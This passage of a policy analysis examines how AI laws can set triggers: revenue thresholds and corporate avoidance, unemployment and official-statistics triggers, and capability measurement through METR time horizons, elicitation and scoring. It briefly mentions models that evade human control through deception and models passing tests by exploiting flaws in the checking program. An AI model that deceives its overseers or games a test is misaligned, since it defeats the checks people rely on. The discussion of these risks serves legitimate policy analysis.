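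In the Spanish and American studies, companies lowered the measured figure by roughly 2% to 9% of the threshold. For SB 53, that would be $10 million to $45 million, which would matter only to a developer whose revenue is already close to the $500 million threshold. Few frontier developers stay in that range for long. Anthropic passed through it within a year, and would have had to give up almost nine-tenths of its 2025 sales to stay under the threshold. SB 53's extra duties cost far too little to justify that.

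A slow-growing developer with $520 million in revenue might think differently, as might any developer facing a trigger that costs it billions. A regulator could not use the economists' method to catch them, because bunching shows up only in large numbers of companies, and even then it does not identify which ones are avoiding the rule.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract with exactly that sort of cost. An AI company would promise, before it had any serious prospect of enormous profits, to donate part of them if they ever arrived. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, define profit as income before income taxes. Their illustrative trigger takes the company's consolidated annual profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, as estimated by a body such as the World Bank. The company owes:

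- nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world product
- 1% of profit between 0.1% and 1%
- 20% of profit between 1% and 10%
- 50% of any profit above 10%

Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world product, so it would have owed nothing.

The gradual scale itself discourages avoidance. O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that a sudden jump in what a company owes gives it a clear motive to stay just below the threshold, whereas under their brackets it always gains from earning another dollar of profit. By contrast, SB 53's heavier duties begin all at once. The definition of profit used for the brackets is a weaker defence against avoidance, because pre-tax income includes non-cash items such as Anthropic's charges on its convertible financing.

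An example shows what happens if the clause covers only the company that signed it. Suppose world product is $100 trillion and a group earns $3 trillion, all of it from its AI developer's models. If the developer books the whole profit, it owes:

- 0% of the first $100 billion = $0
- 1% of the next $900 billion = $9 billion
- 20% of the remaining $2 trillion = $400 billion

The developer owes $409 billion in total. Now suppose it licenses its models cheaply to a sister company that did not sign, and the sister company books $2.1 trillion of the profit. The developer's own profit falls to $900 billion, and it owes 1% of $800 billion, or $8 billion. The low license fee lets the owners keep an extra $401 billion.

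O'Keefe and colleagues would have the parent company sign the clause and apply it to all of its subsidiaries. They say the clause should use the group's combined profits, because otherwise the group could divide the $3 trillion equally among three subsidiaries, which would owe $9 billion each, or $27 billion in total. They also think courts could treat such transfers as fraudulent conveyance (moving assets out of a creditor's reach) or as a breach of the duty to perform a contract in good faith.

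A signatory might also sell its AI assets to a company that is not bound by the clause, and the report's answer to this loophole is less convincing. It argues that such a sale would be bad business, because the sale price would count as profit under the clause, so shareholders would lose from any price below the assets' full value. That is true if the buyer is unrelated, but if the same shareholders own both companies, a low price costs them nothing, because they gain as owners of the buyer what they lose as owners of the seller. The report concedes that other ways around the clause probably remain.

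### Rules that close the gaps

An affiliate rule is the most important protection, and its strength depends on how it defines control. SB 53 refers to control without giving a percentage. The American banking statute treats one company as controlling another if it has at least 25% of any class of voting shares or controls the election of most of the directors. The Federal Reserve can also find that a company has a "controlling influence" even when neither condition is met. A fixed percentage is easy to apply, but a company can avoid it by holding 24%, which is why the statute also includes the more flexible test.

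The banking rule is one of four legal tools that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite to defend their research-spending trigger. Another is the integrated-enterprise test in labour law, which is based on shared operations, management, control of labour relations and ownership. In the 1965 case they cite, the US Supreme Court applied the test to a group of radio stations, so their combined receipts could count towards the labour board's revenue threshold.

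The other two are veil piercing, in which a court holds owners responsible for their company's obligations, and substantive consolidation, in which a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies. Drafters should not rely on these, because courts generally respect separate companies unless a statute or contract requires adding them together. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, which Ball and Ramakrishnan cite for veil piercing, New York's highest court refused to hold a taxi owner personally liable on the facts alleged, although he had divided his fleet among ten companies with two cabs each. In *Owens Corning*, their example of consolidation, the appeals court reversed an order to consolidate.

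Even a well-drafted affiliate rule does not cover a spin-off, in which a widely held company puts its AI business into a new company and gives the new company's shares to its existing shareholders. The same people then own both companies, but no one controls either, so the two are not affiliates. A successor rule would close this gap by applying the old company's status to whoever receives its models or main AI business.

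Using more than one year's figures makes delaying revenue less useful, but how much less depends on how the years are combined. The EU's public version of country-by-country reporting applies once a group has exceeded €750 million in each of two consecutive years, and ends only after two consecutive years below, according to Mondaq's *An overview of the EU public country by country reporting rules*. Under a $500 million version of this test, a developer with revenues of $520 million, $490 million, $530 million and $495 million would never be covered. A test based on average revenue over the four years would cover it, since the average is about $509 million. The EU test would also have left Anthropic out after its 2025 results, because its 2024 revenue was too low. A better rule for AI would apply the duties after one year above the threshold and lift them only after two or three years below.

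Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers a company that spent more than $1 billion in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. Including planned spending stops a developer from escaping coverage for a year by starting late, but somebody has to prove what the company planned.

For spending triggers, Casper and colleagues recommend an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a reason for every exclusion. They would also count the cost of a model that the developer itself released openly within, say, the previous six months. They would set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which could trigger the rule, because a project can be cheap but use a lot of compute, or the reverse.

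A general anti-avoidance clause covers schemes the drafters did not foresee. It lets the decider ignore an arrangement if one of its main purposes was to stay under the threshold. Motive is hard to prove, so the clause could include a rebuttable presumption. If a developer ended the year within 10% of the threshold after moving contracts or assets out of the group, it would count as over the threshold unless it showed a genuine commercial reason for the move. HTC could probably have shown one by pointing to a real sale to an unrelated buyer.

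### Whether evasion would be obvious

Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate the objection that developers will divide their research spending among several companies. They reply that few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier, so bad-faith evasion by any of them would probably be "particularly obvious".

A company would probably struggle to hide a large gap between its actual and reported spending. If a company widely known to have spent $5 billion on AI research reported $900 million, its regulator would question the figure, and suppliers' records would help check it. Underreporting is harder to detect near the threshold, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company spent $980 million or $1.02 billion, especially if AI is only part of its research.

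The record on tax also suggests that being conspicuous does little to deter companies. *Anticipatory effects of corporate tax shaming* (2026) cites an estimate that companies with more than €750 million in revenue account for about 95% of the profits shifted to tax havens. These companies are among the best known in the world, and economists publish estimates of the total, yet multinationals still shifted a third of their foreign profits in 2023. Ball and Ramakrishnan could fairly answer that tax law largely treats the companies in a group as separate, while their trigger need not. But then the affiliate rule, not conspicuousness, would stop companies from staying below the threshold, and their sample clause, which they offer only as an illustration, does not contain such a rule.

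Their reply also addresses only companies acting in bad faith. Two unrelated companies might each spend $700 million a year on a shared model because neither wants to pay for it alone. The project could be widely publicized, yet neither company would have spent $1 billion. Casper and colleagues would count the two as a single developer, because their definition includes separate legal entities in a formal partnership.

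## Using job losses and national statistics as triggers

A trigger based on employment or national income is attractive mainly because a developer cannot change a figure such as the national unemployment rate by moving contracts to an affiliate or delivering a licence in January. Government statisticians publish the figures on a fixed timetable. However, it is difficult to establish what part AI played in a change and to decide which version of a figure counts.

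### Automatic triggers, existing and proposed

The United States has had an automatic labour-market trigger since 1970. The Extended Benefits programme lengthens unemployment insurance in any state where unemployment is high. Under its standard test, the share of insured workers claiming benefits must average at least 5% over 13 weeks and be at least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years. The second condition can end the extra benefits during a long slump. If a state's rate rises to 8% and stays there, after two years it is no higher than the average it is compared with, so the state fails the test.

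Anthropic (2026), in its *Economic Policy Framework*, complains that these triggers "can fire late and unevenly" and suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states. It would use the national unemployment rate as the "primary trigger" for a wider set of policies:

- at about 5%, capital accounts for citizens, wage insurance and training grants
- at about 10%, longer unemployment insurance, payments to people who have exhausted it, and rules on how fast companies may replace workers
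- above historical peaks, lasting income support, perhaps paid for by new taxes on capital or AI use

This is a policy outline, and a drafter would have to add most parts of a trigger. It doesn't specify how long unemployment must stay at 10% or who decides whether it has. "Historical peaks" is also ambiguous. The official monthly series, which begins in 1948, peaked at 14.8% in April 2020, but economists put the rate in 1933 at about 25%.

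OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a summary of a paper from April 2026, proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". It does not specify how to measure disruption, where to set the threshold or who decides. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "early and exploratory".

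Anthropic's trigger would apply at 10% unemployment whatever the cause, while OpenAI's wording requires somebody to determine that AI was responsible.

Whether a trigger should require evidence that AI caused the job losses depends on the policy it activates. A laid-off worker needs income whether the cause was AI or a banking crisis, so a benefits clause can ignore the cause. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to OpenAI's idea of aid for "industry-specific displacement" on these grounds, comparing it to the restrictive eligibility rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. A tax on AI developers or a limit on automation is harder to justify without a finding about cause, because unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, as it did when the American rate reached 10%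 in October 2009.

### What the unemployment rate leaves out

The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. People without a job who have not looked for one in the past four weeks generally don't count as unemployed, so the rate can fall because people stop looking.

In November 2026 the US unemployment rate fell to 4.0% although employers cut 6,000 jobs. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes this fall to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. The number of unemployed people fell by about 0.9 million over that year, so the number in work hardly changed.

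The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives 6.9 million unemployed people in November, which implies a labour force of about 172.5 million. It also counts 5.5 million people outside the labour force who want a job. Including them changes the result considerably:

- official rate = 6.9 ÷ 172.5 = 4.0%
- rate including everyone who wants a job = (6.9 + 5.5) ÷ (172.5 + 5.5) = 7.0%

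This matters most for Anthropic's highest tier, in which job searches last for years and some people stop looking. Those people would no longer be counted in the unemployment rate that is supposed to trigger the help. Anthropic also recommends watching labour force participation, underemployment and wages. A clause could instead use the share of the adult population in work, which was 59.3% in November, although that figure also falls as a population ages.

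Anthropic's list of signals includes the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. It suits a clause about taxing or sharing AI profits, because it would fall if income shifted from wages to profits, even if nobody lost a job. But statisticians have to decide how to treat the self-employed, whose income is partly pay and partly profit. Suppose national income is $25 trillion, employees receive $15 trillion and the self-employed earn $2 trillion. The labour share is 60% if none of the self-employed income counts as pay and 68% if all of it does, so a clause with a threshold of 62% would have to specify which method to use.

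### Attributing job losses to AI

New York has tried the simplest method of attribution, asking the employer. Under the state's version of the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, businesses with at least 50 employees must give notice of mass layoffs. In March 2025 the state's labour department added a question to the notice form about whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology.

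About a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box (National Law Review, 2026). *New York Requires Companies to Disclose AI Role in Mass Layoffs* puts the number of workers affected at nearly 28,300. As of 3 December 2026, still no notice had cited AI, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

In public, however, employers often name AI as a reason for cutting jobs. Giella cites figures from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks job-cut announcements, in which employers gave AI as a reason for 142,393 American job cuts between January and November 2026. That was 21% of all the cuts the firm counted, and up from 54,694 a year earlier. The Challenger figures and the New York notices cover different places and periods, but if AI had contributed to even 5% of the New York layoffs, notices covering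 about 1,400 workers should have mentioned it.

Employers in New York seem likely to under-report, because ticking the box brings bad publicity and no benefit. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, also said employers lack clear guidance on what counts and whether they must answer. The public figure may be too high, since investors may prefer news that a company is automating to news that its sales are weak. These possible errors make both counts too unreliable to decide who pays a tax.

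Even an honest employer may not know whether AI caused a layoff. Suppose a company installs an AI system in its call centre in January, loses a large client in March and dismisses 100 of its 200 agents in April. Without the AI system, it might have kept 40 of those 100 agents, or none. New York asks whether technology "contributed", so the company should probably tick the box. California's SB 951, signed in September 2026, requires extra disclosures when AI or other automation "caused" the layoff, in Littler's wording (*California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, 2026). Under that test, the company could reasonably say that AI did not cause the layoff.

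Layoff notices also miss jobs that disappear without a mass layoff. For example, an employer that stops recruiting graduates does not have to file a notice. Anthropic points to weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

More reporting is on the way, though none of these measures attaches a further duty to the total:

- California will publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement under SB 951, which takes effect in July 2027. Littler notes that the penalties for breaking the state's layoff-notice law stay the same.
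- Connecticut has required employers since October to address AI in their layoff notices.
- In New York, both houses passed a bill requiring annual reports on AI from businesses with more than 50 employees, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it in August, as New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) shows.
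- In Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026.

A legislature that needs a finding about what caused a layoff can also let workers or unions petition a public agency, which then investigates, as the Labor Department did under Trade Adjustment Assistance. Workers would have a reason to come forward, but case-by-case decisions are slow.

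The other option is to compare employment statistics across occupations. If employment fell by 6% in occupations highly exposed to AI and by 2% elsewhere, an agency could attribute the four-point difference to AI. The result would depend heavily on which occupations the agency called exposed, and a slump confined to the software industry would look like an effect of AI. However, employers could not change the result by leaving a box on a form blank.

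### How much official figures change

The monthly American payroll figure comes from a survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes a first estimate within weeks and revises it in each of the next two months as late replies arrive. Once a year it also corrects the total for March against the tax records that nearly all employers file for unemployment insurance. The size of this correction, the benchmark revision, has varied a lot:

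| Total for March of | Preliminary revision | Final revision |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 |
| 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 |
| 2026 | −79,000 | Due February 2027 |

The 2025 figure in the last column is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026), and the 2024 figure is from Sheehan's *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000* (2026). Sheehan gives the 2025 revision as 898,000, which is seasonally adjusted, so a trigger clause also has to specify whether it uses seasonally adjusted figures.

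The revision of 862,000 jobs was only 0.5% of total employment, though the average revision over the previous ten years was 0.2%. It was much larger relative to the monthly changes that a trigger might use, since earlier estimates had overstated job growth by an average of about 72,000 a month in the year to March 2025. A trigger based on falling employment could have missed several months of real losses.

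The unemployment rate comes from a separate survey of households, and BLS revises it much less, mainly to update the seasonal adjustment. That is a good reason to prefer it, despite what it leaves out.

### A trigger that fires on the first estimate

Suppose a law starts an extra unemployment benefit whenever payroll employment falls in a month. On 7 August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated that employers had cut 23,000 jobs in July, which would have started the benefit. On 4 September, BLS revised July to a gain of 21,000, a figure that would not have met the law's condition. Horsley (2026), in *The U.S. added only 29,000 jobs in September*, reports that BLS later lowered its July and August estimates by a combined 60,000.

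An average of three months would have avoided the false start. The estimates available on 7 August, in Fox Business' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in July* (2026), were gains of 63,000 for May and 20,000 for June and the loss of 23,000 for July:

(63,000 + 20,000 − 23,000) ÷ 3 = +20,000

| Figure the clause uses | Result for July 2026 | When available |
|---|---|---|
| First release | −23,000: benefit starts | 7 August 2026 |
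| First revision | +21,000: no benefit | 4 September 2026 |
| Three-month average at first release | +20,000: no benefit | 7 August 2026 |
| Figure after the benchmark revision | Not yet known | About February 2028 |

Averaging delays the trigger slightly. If employment had been growing by 50,000 a month and then began falling by 90,000 a month, the average would still be slightly positive after the first bad month, so the benefit would start a month late. Waiting for the benchmark would delay it by about a year and a half, too late to help somebody who has just lost a job.

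For benefits, the best trigger is probably a three-month average as first published, with a rule that no one has to repay because of later revisions. The threshold should also be well away from zero, so that the law doesn't treat a loss such as November's 6,000 jobs, which BLS described as "essentially unchanged", as a downturn. A tax on companies can wait longer, so the clause could collect a provisional payment based on the average and settle the difference after the benchmark revision.

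### Political pressure on the statistics office

President Trump fired the head of BLS, Erika McEntarfer, in August 2025, after a report showed weak job growth in July and large downward revisions for the previous two months. He accused her of manipulating the figures but offered no evidence. The American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026) recounts that the administration called the agency "broken" in September 2025, after BLS published the preliminary revision of 911,000.

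Trump then nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the agency, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. A career deputy ran BLS until 7 August 2026, when the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had worked there since 2015 (Mutikani 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Mutikani reports no evidence that anyone has manipulated the data. BLS kept publishing unwelcome figures, including large downward revisions a few hours before the confirmation vote.

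The pressure does not appear to have distorted the numbers, but the agency is weaker. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. The administration had already disbanded outside advisory boards, and it is removing job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees. Erica Groshen, a former head of BLS, fears that staff at the statistical agencies will be among them.

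A trigger gives a government another reason to interfere with a statistic, because the figure determines whether the government must spend money. The government can interfere without falsifying anything, by cutting a survey's budget or changing a definition. Holders of Argentina's growth-linked securities went to court over a change in how the country calculated growth. A clause can guard against this by requiring the method in use when the law passed and naming an independent body to recalculate the figure if the method changes.

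The clause also needs a rule for missing data. During the 43-day government shutdown in 2025, BLS could not collect the household survey for October, so the United States has no unemployment rate for that month. The clause could use the average of the months on either side. Switching to a private source is riskier because its figures can differ widely from the official ones. ADP, a payroll company, estimated that private employers added 38,000 jobs in August 2026. The first BLS estimate, reported in Fox Business' *Job growth rebounded in August with solid gains* (2026), was 127,000.

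### Compared with company accounts

National figures are much harder for a developer to manipulate than its own accounts. A change of a tenth of a percentage point in the American unemployment rate represents about 170,000 people, and comparison with tax records eventually reveals errors in the payroll survey. National income figures are easier to distort in a small country. Ireland's measured output jumped by about a quarter in 2015, largely because a few multinationals had moved assets there.

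A count of AI-related layoffs lacks this advantage because employers supply it themselves. They also prepare their own accounts, but no auditor checks the reasons they give for layoffs and no accounting standard defines those reasons, so the count is for now the weakest economic trigger.

Company accounts are better than national statistics for deciding who owes a duty. An unemployment rate of 10% doesn't identify any developer as responsible, and a developer that had behaved well couldn't avoid the consequence. Accounts are also easier to contest, because a court can order a company to produce its books but can't readily re-run a survey whose respondents were promised confidentiality. When a national statistic triggers a duty to pay benefits, the government both produces the figure and bears the cost, much as a developer under SB 53 determines its own status.

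A tax on AI companies could therefore use a national figure to set when the tax begins and each company's audited accounts to set how much that company pays.

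## Defining a capability and measuring whether a model has it

Capability has no natural unit, unlike revenue, which is measured in dollars, or unemployment, which is measured as a percentage of the labour force. Someone has to turn a phrase such as "expert-level help with a biological weapon" into a set of tasks, a score and a rule for interpreting the score. Legislators have mostly left this to others.

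### How laws have described capability

The EU's AI Act has the loosest definition. A model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Evaluators are supposed to use suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, but the Act doesn't name any. The reference point also moves as newer models improve, so on a literal reading, a model that was among the most advanced in 2024 no longer qualifies in late 2026, even though its capabilities haven't changed. In practice, the Commission doesn't have to settle this for most models, because the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds a threshold.

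President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined capability in terms of danger. Its main definition, which LawAI discusses in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, covered any model that showed "high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously threaten security, or that "could be easily modified" to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

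The order's phrase "easily modified" covered models that would become dangerous only after a little cheap retraining. A model also counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. That makes sense when someone might steal the model or remove the safeguards, but it also covers models that pose little risk as sold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk for similar reasons. The order never defined "high" performance. It told the Commerce Department to write the technical conditions and used compute thresholds in the meantime.

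The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, names specific abilities but sets almost no thresholds for them. It would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, describes the first as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.

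A model needs only one of the bill's listed traits to be covered, and a violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Almost any chatbot can deceive a human if someone instructs it to, so without a threshold, the deception trait could cover nearly every model on sale. Reason points out that the sponsors' own press release says today's models have two of the listed traits. The sponsors might not mind such broad coverage, since they also want to pause advanced AI, but a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular model has a trait that the bill gives no way to measure.

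The bill's main definition has a similar gap. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, describes superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A model that tied with people in every field would meet the summary's definition but not the one Stan describes. Neither version specifies whether the humans are average adults or leading experts.

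### The benchmark clause that California dropped

The most exact wording came from SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The version the state Senate passed that May covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to a model trained with that much compute in 2024, measured on commonly used general benchmarks. The drafters added this second test to keep the compute threshold from going out of date as training became more efficient.

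Unlike the EU's definition, this one had a fixed reference point. But by public estimates no developer had trained a model with 10²⁶ operations when the Senate voted, so anyone applying the clause would have had to guess how such a model would score. The clause also didn't specify which benchmarks counted or how to combine the results if a model did better on some and worse on others.

After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly replaced the benchmark clause with a cost test. To be covered, a model now had to use more than 10²⁶ operations in training and also cost more than $100 million to train, at average market prices for cloud computing. This narrowed the bill, which had previously also covered models below the compute threshold if they met the benchmark clause.

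The difference would have grown as computing became cheaper. Running 20,000 chips for 145 days performs about 10²⁶ operations and takes roughly 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $139 million, so the final bill would have covered a model trained with slightly more computing than this. The same model would have been exempt if the price fell to $1.40, because the run would then cost $97 million. A state agency could have updated the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold.

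### Measuring capability in hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has made the best-known attempt to give capability a unit. Its researchers Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of them, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The hours measure how long the work takes a person. The model may finish in minutes, and it may fail at many shorter tasks.

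To calculate the horizon, METR gives each task a human completion time, has the model attempt all of them, and fits a curve showing how success falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. The standard curve is

log(odds of success) = b × (log H − log t)

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, t is the human time for the task, H is the horizon and b is how steeply success falls. If b is 1, the odds are simply H ÷ t. A model with a 12-hour horizon then has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, on a three-hour task.

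A clause therefore has to specify the success rate as well as the number of hours. This model would exceed a ten-hour threshold at 50% success but not at 80%, where its horizon is three hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest time-horizon figures. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

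### Choosing the tasks

Whoever picks the tasks has to judge whether they represent the ability the law covers. METR's original suite combined two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 shorter tasks, and nearly all of it was software work. A 27-hour time horizon on such tasks is weak evidence of whether a model can help someone grow a virus.

The choice matters even within software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's own data on the work their staff give to AI. At 80% success, the chart-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, because Naam used a general index of capability rather than METR's tests of the same models. Work inside a company is also messier than a test with clear instructions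 and an automatic check. A trigger based on the test would apply long before one based on company records, and a drafter could defend either.

### Setting the human baseline

The tester also has to decide which people to compare the model with and how to treat their failed attempts. METR times people with relevant expertise. According to a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), METR averages the times of successful attempts only. Where nobody succeeded, it uses an estimate.

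Suppose three engineers attempt a task. One finishes in four hours, and the other two give up after eight hours each. The average successful attempt took four hours, but the group worked 20 hours for one success. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Differences between people have a larger effect. If METR's experts were consistently faster or slower than typical ones by as much as individuals usually differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's data are better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether one model has passed a set number of hours.

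Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold within such a range would be a poor one, because a trivial improvement could carry a model past it. The best models passed this range long ago, but a suite of longer tasks could have another like it.

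For weapons, evaluators usually compare people who have the model with people who don't. Raman and colleagues recommend judging whether an increase in risk is "minimal" or "substantial" against an appropriate base case. Suppose 10% of novices complete a laboratory procedure using a search engine, 18% using last year's model and 20% using the new one. The new model adds 10 percentage points over a search engine but only two over last year's model. If the base case is updated every year, a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any of them being judged substantial.

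### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. Testers choose the model's instructions, tools, memory, computing power and number of attempts. They also have to decide when to stop, because a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that they haven't found the right setup.

A model's score can depend heavily on the test setup. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, and scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the higher score, and Mowshowitz reports both in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A law with an 80% threshold would have covered the model if it was tested on the adapted setup but not on the standard one.

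The test setup can change which company has to comply. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. A law with a 75% threshold on that setup would have applied to Anthropic's model but not to OpenAI's, although OpenAI's had the only perfect score, on a different setup.

A standard setup makes results comparable between developers and easier to defend in court. The best setup anyone can find better shows what the model can do, and Biden's order was closer to this approach because it included models that someone could easily modify. As long as the setup didn't give the model the answers, the higher score is probably the right one for a clause about dangerous capabilities, because anyone who wants to misuse a model will also look for the setup that works best.

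The number of attempts can matter just as much. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in five attempts is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

The model fails a 50% threshold if it gets one attempt and passes easily if it gets five. Five attempts are realistic for breaking into a computer, where a failed attempt often has no consequences and success is obvious. They are less realistic for a laboratory experiment in which each attempt takes a month and the person can't tell which instructions were wrong.

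### Scoring the result

Scoring is simple when a computer can check the answer. The scorer still has to decide whether to count a pass that the model got by exploiting a flaw in the checking program. Doing so is cheating on a programming task, but it may demonstrate the ability that a hacking task is meant to measure.

Other abilities can't be tested against an answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from METR's November update that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that long time horizons on checkable tasks don't carry over fully to choosing research directions. But the first result depends on the opinion of METR's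 staff, and a developer could ask a court why other experts' opinions shouldn't count.

### Why measurement is getting harder

Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them, so comparing models with those people no longer distinguishes a strong model from a much stronger one. The tasks that remain difficult tend to be long, hard to score, or both.

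METR's first set of tasks had already become too easy for the strongest models. Most took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval is so wide because the model solved almost everything in the suite, there were few very long tasks, and the human times for many of those were guessed instead of measured.

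Longer tasks are expensive to add. Having two experts attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work. At $150 an hour that is $480,000, and some of the experts will fail and need replacing. The new tasks also don't stay difficult for long. If a suite's longest tasks are four times the best model's horizon, the horizon will catch up in about seven months at the current pace.

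A statute that names a particular test can be out of date before it takes effect. When the ARC-AGI-3 test was released in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%, and eight months later one of them scored 100%. LawAI suggests describing the capability in general terms in the statute and putting the specific measurement criteria in regulations, which an agency can update.

### Turning a score into a yes or no

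Suppose a law applies to any model that can solve more than half of a certain class of tasks, and a model solves 56 of 100 sample tasks. A different sample would probably have given a slightly different score. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the margin of error for a percentage, runs from about 46% to 65%.

A rule that compares the score itself, known as the point estimate, with the 50% threshold applies to this model because the score is 56%. A rule that requires the lower end of the interval to be above 50% doesn't apply. A cautious legislature could write a rule that applies unless the upper end is below 50%.

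| Decision rule | Score needed out of 100 | Result for a score of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of interval above 50% | 60 | Trigger doesn't apply |
| Point estimate above 50% | 51 | Trigger applies |
| Upper end of interval above 50% | 41 | Trigger applies |

More tasks would narrow the interval. For a score of 56% to clear the threshold under the lower-end rule, the six-point gap has to be more than 1.96 standard errors. A single pass-or-fail result has a standard deviation of 0.5 when the true rate is 50%, so the number of tasks needed is

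n = (1.96 × 0.5 ÷ 0.06)² ≈ 267

or about 270. This assumes that the model scores 56% again on the larger test. If 56% is its true rate, it will score lower about half the time, and a tester who wants an 80% chance of a clear result needs about 540 tasks.

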